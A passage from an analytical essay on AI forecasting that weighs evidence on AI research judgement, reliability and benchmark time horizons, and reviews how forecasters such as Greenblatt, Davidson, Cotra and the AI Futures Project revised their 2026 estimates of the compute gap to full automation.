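Greenblatt thinks AI's performance drops much more between the first class and the second than between the second and the third. Companies can use RL on both of the first two, so AI's advantage on the first must come largely from what happens while it is working. On tasks in the first class, it writes tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and starts again, so a bad decision wastes some time but seldom ruins the project.

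In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was between a month and several years. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected a factor of 4. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizon on the easily checked tasks was therefore 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary company work.

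At the slopes from METR's data, lengthening a horizon that much takes 1.7 to 4.7 OOMs of effective compute. AI would need roughly that much more before it could do ordinary company tasks as long as the easily checked ones it can already do. Greenblatt's April estimates implied a similar distance in coding, but this is weak confirmation because both figures rest on one person's impressions.

Greenblatt also ran trials using a program that coordinates many AI agents. Two of these were software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs, missing features and poor code. The agents often chose bad priorities or decided they were finished too early, but they could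 recover by continuing to work.

The same setup did much worse at an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, and was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. This task was also easy to check, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. An agent can use a clear score to test its ideas, but it still has to come up with them.

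The uneven results within OpenAI don't quite fit the first premise either. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), even though coding is supposed to be a strength of AI. The coding tasks may be harder, but the result suggests that we can't predict what AI will do well just by asking whether a computer could grade the answer.

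### Is judgement improving more slowly?

In the trials on AI safety research, the biggest obstacle was that AI made poor choices or rated bad work as good. Greenblatt suspects that this judgement comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. Pretraining was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

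This could add a lot to the end of the gap. Kokotajlo's inputs for an Automated Coder imply that coding has about 2.1 OOMs left. If judgement has equally far to go and improves at a half to a third of the pace, it will take 4.2 to 6.3 OOMs. But nobody has a scale for comparing the two distances, and the pace may have changed. If judgement improves with pretraining, this year's faster pretraining progress at OpenAI should have sped it up too. Greenblatt said in March that this might happen.

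*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research judgement directly. It gave models eight AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and adapting an existing model. To separate judgement from programming skill, the study had the model under test choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. The study also recruited 24 human experts, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the score a person reached in 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

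Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Each doubling now takes a gain of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, instead of 15.7. At 8.8 points per OOM, the rate from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, this is 0.5 OOMs instead of 1.8. If the multiplier measures the same thing as Lifland's fourfold difference between the best and median researchers, AI could improve by that much in about 1 OOM.

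On the same test, the quality of the models' final answers, measured against the experts', doubles only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. In machine learning, a slightly better score can take much more compute, so a model can save half the time and still finish only a little ahead. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. The strongest human researchers measured the random variation first, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

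All eight problems came with a quick, clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. They examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The human experts hadn't invented anything either, so this is better evidence of what a 40-hour problem requires than of a weakness specific to AI.

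*TasteVal* doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with the work of human research communities. Across more than 90,000 proposals, AI agents fell well short, mainly because they were bad at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. But scoring proposals by their resemblance to human research penalises good ideas that nobody else had. *rTaste* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a study in which AI-generated ideas had an advantage over human ones on paper but lost it when researchers carried them out. Agents are also bad at judging when they have enough evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the conclusion in its title, though its authors call the findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate.

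Researchers at OpenAI have similar complaints about agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may have come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they examined, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

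A skill that is hard to check can still have a usable training signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge which research will have more impact. The model also worked in fields outside its training data, which is evidence against Greenblatt's view that judgement transfers poorly. Papers get cited for being on fashionable topics as well as good ones, so the model may have learned to favour both.

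The second premise was therefore better supported in March 2026 than it is now. AI's judgement is catching up quickly where experiments give fast feedback, but it is much less clear whether it is catching up at deciding what is worth doing. Faster progress in research judgement would also speed up the crossing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate they measured into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the parts of judgement they didn't measure improve equally fast.

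### How reliable are the best models?

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group varies one simple problem, for example by changing names or rearranging a picture. Google's researchers gave 18 models six tries at each question, without tools. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

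The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged only 86% on consistency, a stricter measure that requires every answer to be right. Small differences in accuracy grow quickly under that requirement. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, but on consistency they scored 92.4% and 63.0%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little on visual problems. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol problems, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Reasoning for longer lets a model recheck its arithmetic, but it doesn't correct a misread picture.

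These error rates are higher than we should expect in everyday use, because the test's designers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without a calculator or the internet got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, which is worse than the best models. Nobody tested people on the stricter measure, so the exam doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people overall. AI does fail on different kinds of questions than people do. In the larger set of questions from which the exam was drawn, people did best on the visual ones and worst on maths and symbols, while models did the reverse.

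Perception is a weak point, but it too seems to be improving about as fast as the models' stronger skills. The consistency score on visual questions rose from 73.9% to 90.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% to 62.4% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The OpenAI models' failure rate fell by 62% on visual questions and 77% on maths, while the Fable models' fell by a little under half on both.

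### Assisting a worker or replacing one

An unreliable assistant can be very useful to a firm because someone catches its mistakes. It must be much more reliable to replace that person.

Suppose a clerk processes invoices at a cost of $5 each. AI can process them for almost nothing, and the clerk can check one for $1. If the clerk finds a mistake, redoing the invoice costs $5. If a mistake gets through, sorting it out costs $50. For 100 invoices (again with invented numbers), the costs are:

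| AI's error rate | Clerk alone | AI, clerk checks everything | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $125 | $250 |
| 1% | $500 | $105 | $50 |

With a clerk checking, the better AI saves the firm only another $20, and the clerk still has to read every invoice. Without a clerk, it makes the difference between a bad idea and a good one. Removing the clerk pays once the error rate falls below

1 ÷ (50 − 5) = 2.2%.

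If a missed mistake cost $5,000, the error rate would have to be below 0.02%.

AI may therefore become able to take over low-stakes work long before high-stakes work, which widens the gap. At Davidson's 20% mark, many people are still available to check what AI produces, but by 100%, AI has to do the checking too. A second AI might check the first one's work well, unless both make the same mistakes. On *Humanity's First Exam*, models from different companies often failed the same version of a question. In one group of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

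Making AI more reliable could take much more compute. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's forecast that at the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks but a 90% horizon of hours or days. The first horizon is at least a hundred times longer than the second, and on the METR slopes, a hundredfold increase takes 2.2 to 5.3 OOMs more compute.

This probably overstates the problem. Greenblatt points out that a 50% success rate mostly means AI can do some tasks and not others, rather than failing at random. If a firm knows which tasks AI fails, it can give those to people and stop checking the rest. In Google's exam, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Only the second kind of failure forces a firm to keep checking work that AI can usually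 do.

It would help if AI could tell when it was likely to be wrong. In the invoice example, an AI with a 5% error rate that flagged 10 invoices, including all five mistakes, would cut the cost from $125 to $35. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this ability as part of reliability, along with consistency and resistance to small changes in the task. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their results date from February, before most of the models in Google's exam came out.

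The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it doesn't measure how much of the work could go ahead without the supervisor.

### Has the early start happened?

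The third premise is true almost by definition, since Davidson's end point requires AI to do every cognitive task. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) similarly argue that faster progress on some research tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

Strong skills can sometimes make up for weak ones. Greenblatt often compensated for AI's poor judgement by having it do a project much more thoroughly, including work that a good researcher would have skipped. Greenblatt also imagines AI doing easily checked software tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but improving at nothing else. AI research would still speed up enormously, because researchers would find ways to use a great deal of even this narrow skill. Full automation requires AI to do every task acceptably, but not necessarily to reach a human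 level in every skill.

The weakest step is the conclusion that AI reaches the 20% mark early. AI can probably do between 3% and 20% of cognitive work, so it hasn't clearly reached that mark yet, even though it can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for over a century. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so even complete mastery of mathematics would barely raise the wage-weighted share of work that AI can do. Software is a bigger field, but strength in software alone doesn't bring AI to 20% of all paid work. Unless AI's strong skills cover a large part of the economy, unevenness delays full automation without helping AI reach 20% sooner.

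If the last tasks are automated later but the 20% mark stays where it was, the gap still widens. Greenblatt expected a 4-fold advantage on easily checked tasks, but it was 20-fold. That five-fold difference corresponds to 0.8 to 1.8 OOMs on the METR slopes, which gives a rough idea of how much the gap might widen. If Davidson would have been equally surprised, and if other kinds of work are as uneven as software, the gap might be 5 or 6 OOMs instead of 4. Neither condition is established, and the recent gains in perception and research judgement are evidence against a wider gap, so unevenness is only a fairly weak reason to lean towards one.

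### Learning on the job

The lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience, could be holding AI back at many different tasks. A person who joins a company learns how it works and improves for years, while an AI model stops learning when its training ends, apart from any notes it can carry from one task to the next. Continual learning would let a model adapt to a particular job. A company could also use it to work on the model's weaknesses without designing new training for each one.

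METR's comparison of contractors and staff suggests how much continual learning might help. If it gave AI the same 5- to 18-fold advantage that the staff had on their own code, AI's time horizon on such work would lengthen by that factor, equivalent to 0.8 to 3.3 OOMs of effective compute. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, and some of the difference may come from skill rather than familiarity with the code.

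Continual learning's effect on the gap depends on which tasks it helps with. If it helped equally with everything, it would act like a sudden increase in effective compute. AI would cross the gap faster, but the gap would be just as wide. If it helped mainly with the last tasks to be automated, the gap would be narrower. Familiarity matters in most jobs, including fairly simple ones, so continual learning would probably help AI reach the 20% mark as well as full automation. It would help least with decisions whose results take years to appear, because an AI can't learn from an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

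## Which forecasters have revised their estimates

During 2026, most forecasters who follow this question moved their estimates for full automation earlier, some by several years. Faster progress accounts for most of these revisions. None of them includes a new estimate of the size of the compute gap.

### Davidson since 2023

Davidson does not appear to have replaced his estimate of 4 OOMs. Much of his later work concerns what happens after AI has automated AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether progress would then keep accelerating even if companies had no additional chips.

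The answer depends on the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, it takes 71% as long, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, it takes twice as long, and progress peters out. Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles that could slow things down even if r is high: researchers may need ever more compute to find better algorithms, and every new system takes time to train. The model starts with AI research already automated, so it doesn't need a figure for how much compute that took.

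In November 2026, METR's investigation of Anthropic led Davidson to reconsider how far AI is from fully automating AI research. He concluded that it is closer than he had thought and is also getting there faster. Being closer could mean that full automation takes less effective compute than he thought, or that existing AI is further along, and he doesn't say which.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about two years' worth of progress over this period, and this produced much more extra research labour than he had expected from a rise of that size. If each order of magnitude of compute automates more research than expected, fewer orders of magnitude separate partial from full automation. This comes close to a revised estimate of the compute gap, though only for AI research.

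We can roughly estimate how wide that narrower kind of gap might be. Two years of growth at 1.08 OOMs a year is 2.2 OOMs. Anthropic's staff survey put the uplift near the start of the period at 1.25. By late 2026 it was about 4 on Greenblatt's assumptions, or about 10 in Cotra's estimate. Davidson's rule from 2023 converts each uplift into a range for the share of tasks automated, and 1.25 becomes 7% to 20%. If the share rises in a straight line with each OOM, the gap from 20% to 100% is

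80 × 2.2 ÷ (percentage points gained).

| Labour uplift in late 2026 | Share of AI research automated | Implied gap for AI research (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% to 75% | 5.9 to 3.2 |
| 10 | 54% to 90% | 3.7 to 2.5 |

Davidson's estimate of 4 orders of magnitude falls inside the overall range, so his surprise about research labour is only a weak reason to lower it. The true uncertainty is wider than that range, because the survey covered only heavy users of a coding tool and a straight line leaves out any long tail of difficult tasks.

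Davidson also became more cautious in his reading of the evidence. In the first version of his post, he wrote that the acceleration ruled out the strong views about compute bottlenecks that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

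### The AI Futures Project: later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. The model behind its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The December 2025 model gave 2032. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better modelling of how AI speeds up research accounted for more of this delay than new evidence did. The forecasters now expected slower progress because they thought AI would help less with research in the years before it could do all of it.

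They were also very uncertain. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Kokotajlo adopted a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizon, which is another change in the estimated speed of progress. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

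This cut is the closest any of these forecasters has come to saying that the gap is narrower. It lowers the requirement for full automation of coding but not the point at which AI becomes partly useful, so less compute separates the two. Based on the slopes from METR's data, reaching a horizon one-third as long takes 0.5 to 1.3 fewer OOMs of effective compute. A 4-OOM gap for coding would therefore shrink to between 2.7 and 3.5 OOMs.

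The cut in the horizon from three years to one probably explains less than half of the change in Kokotajlo's date. It removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at METR's 131-day doubling time, while his median moved by about a year and a half. The size of the cut is also a matter of judgement.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Using coding uplift as their main method, they moved their dates only slightly earlier. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

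The project also compares the pace of real AI progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

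The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. That puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though progress had looked slower than the scenario all year. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

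One of their methods keeps the existing model and discards every simulated run that doesn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs is February 2027. But the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs, produced by a model whose forecast had just proved seriously wrong. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

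Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and several of them extend trends measured at Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR is wrong about the cause of the acceleration, several of these dates will be wrong together.

In another extrapolation, Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional ECI point has recently multiplied AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the point before. Extending that pattern gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027, or in July 2027 if AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago. This pattern would narrow the compute gap between partial and full automation of research, but the forecasters report the result as a date rather than an amount of compute.

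The November revision largely reverses the December 2025 revision. Both depend on how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate it. The project had decided that its original forecast overestimated this speedup, but METR's findings suggest that it overcorrected.

### Greenblatt and Cotra

In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back on arguments for very fast AI progress that year. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two hours. By spring 2026, in the Redwood Research post on easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt had raised the estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

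Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but came to think it would probably be faster. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. AI had also completed easily checked projects that would take people months or years. Greenblatt expected companies to train much larger models in 2026, and thought that better software for coordinating agents would get more out of existing ones.

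These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and AI's current position, but one of them could also widen the gap. Greenblatt had come to think that AI is useful for research at a lower level of capability than expected. If the same is true of other work, AI reaches the 20% mark at a lower level of capability than Davidson thought. With the end point unchanged, the gap is then wider, even though full automation comes sooner.

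Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, revised her views twice in 2026. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR's November estimate of about a working week is near the top of her January range.

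Greenblatt's post gives Cotra's median for "parity" in AI research as early 2030, about a year before Greenblatt's own. Parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Her median for parity across the industries that produce AI, including chip factories and power plants, was mid-2032.

The METR report then led Cotra to a much faster scenario. She calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled:

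1. Training compute is not growing faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. With a tenfold uplift, it is as if everyone did ten days of work each day, which is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten. Greenblatt's assumptions gave an uplift of only 4 for the same METR result, partly because that calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

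If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She bases this on the speed of research, and superintelligence is a different milestone from parity, so we can't subtract the new date from early 2030 to find how much she has revised her estimate.

### Patel and the more cautious forecasters

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his estimate more than most. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

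Patel cites METR's report and OpenAI's figures. Daily use of coding agents by the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But his main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. He argues that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works.

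If Patel is right, fully automating AI research requires less capable AI than it would if AI also needed to invent new fields. One weakness in the analogy with mathematics is that testing a training method may tie up thousands of chips, while checking a proof takes very little compute. An AI that works by trying many ideas is therefore less effective in AI research than in mathematics, unless it can predict which ideas are worth testing.

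Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. But unless companies try to slow down, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace in public.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

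The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates than the other forecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047. Both medians are conditional on AI reaching that level this century, and would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report.

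Recent track records are a reason to give the panel's dates less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18. These scores are less informative about full automation, because a forecaster who underestimates how quickly AI learns the next set of tasks could still be right that the last ones will take decades.

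### What each revision changed

The table gives each forecaster's revision, or the current estimate where no earlier one is available for comparison.

| Forecaster | Revision or estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, November 2026 | AI research is closer to full automation and approaching it faster | Speed, and either the end point or AI's current position |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2027–28 to 2032 | Speed |
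| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Speed, plus a lower end point and narrower gap for coding |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | Mainly the forecasting method |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Kokotajlo's Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 to likely in 2027 | Mainly speed |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research by end of 2028: about 15% to just under 30% | Speed and AI's current position |
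| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds | Speed |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence: most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner | Speed, and a lower end point for AI research |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040 | Date only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals: 2047 to 2050 | Date only |

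Most of the revisions in the table concern speed, partly because METR's report, which prompted most of the November revisions, was about speed. Only Kokotajlo explicitly changed a requirement in a way that implies a narrower compute gap. He shortened the horizon he requires, and that change applies only to coding.

### Why forecasters stopped estimating the gap

In 2023 Davidson had only indirect evidence, but by 2025 forecasters had results from systems that could do part of a programmer's job. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the older method of comparing AI with the brain has a surprisingly good record, but argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence of how much effective compute AGI will need.

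Benchmark and uplift measurements are also easier to update. METR can test a new model within weeks, and a company can survey its engineers every few months, but no similar test exists for the 20% mark. Forecasters who want to learn from each new model therefore have good reason to prefer benchmarks and uplift.

Effective compute has become harder to use as a unit too. To measure how much more efficient an algorithm is, we have to decide what counts as equal performance, and that depends on the test. The AI Futures Project also increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. Its website now shows ECI scores by default.

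Davidson asked when AI could do all cognitive work, and treated AI research as one part of it. Many forecasters have since become more interested in when AI could automate coding or AI research, and most of the dates above are for those events. These forecasters expect AI that can do all the research to learn most other work soon afterwards. The rest of the economy matters less to the forecast if they are right, but otherwise their estimates leave out the hardest part of the gap.

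The gap effectively remains, because every model in which AI gradually takes over work needs an assumption about how quickly that happens. In the AI Futures Model, that assumption is the curve for coding tasks. The project also assumes that each OOM adds a constant number of ECI points, so it could publish the scores at which AI can do 20% and 100% of coding and convert the difference into OOMs.

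### What a date leaves out

Two forecasters can agree on a date for very different reasons. Suppose both think that AI has just reached 20% of cognitive work and will reach 100% in two years. One expects a gap of 2 OOMs and growth of 1 OOM a year, while the other expects 4 OOMs and growth of 2 a year. (These numbers are invented.)

Two forecasts can give the same date, two years from now, but assume compute gaps of different widths. If governments limited growth in effective compute to 1 OOM a year, crossing a 2-OOM gap would still take two years, but crossing a 4-OOM gap would take four years instead of two. A wider gap also gives more warning. If companies release a new model every half an OOM, safety researchers would have four generations to study on the way across the 2-OOM gap and eight on the way across the 4-OOM gap.

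Median dates can also mislead about the time between two milestones. In Greenblatt's spring forecast, the median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is about 3.5 years after the median date for parity in AI research. But Greenblatt's median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035. The figures differ because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and together those chances push the later median back. They also differ because early automation of research tends to go with faster progress afterwards.

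Even the better figure of 1.75 years can't be converted into a compute gap without knowing how fast effective compute grows. The gap would be 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) if effective compute grew by 1.38 OOMs a year, and 4.8 OOMs at twice that pace.
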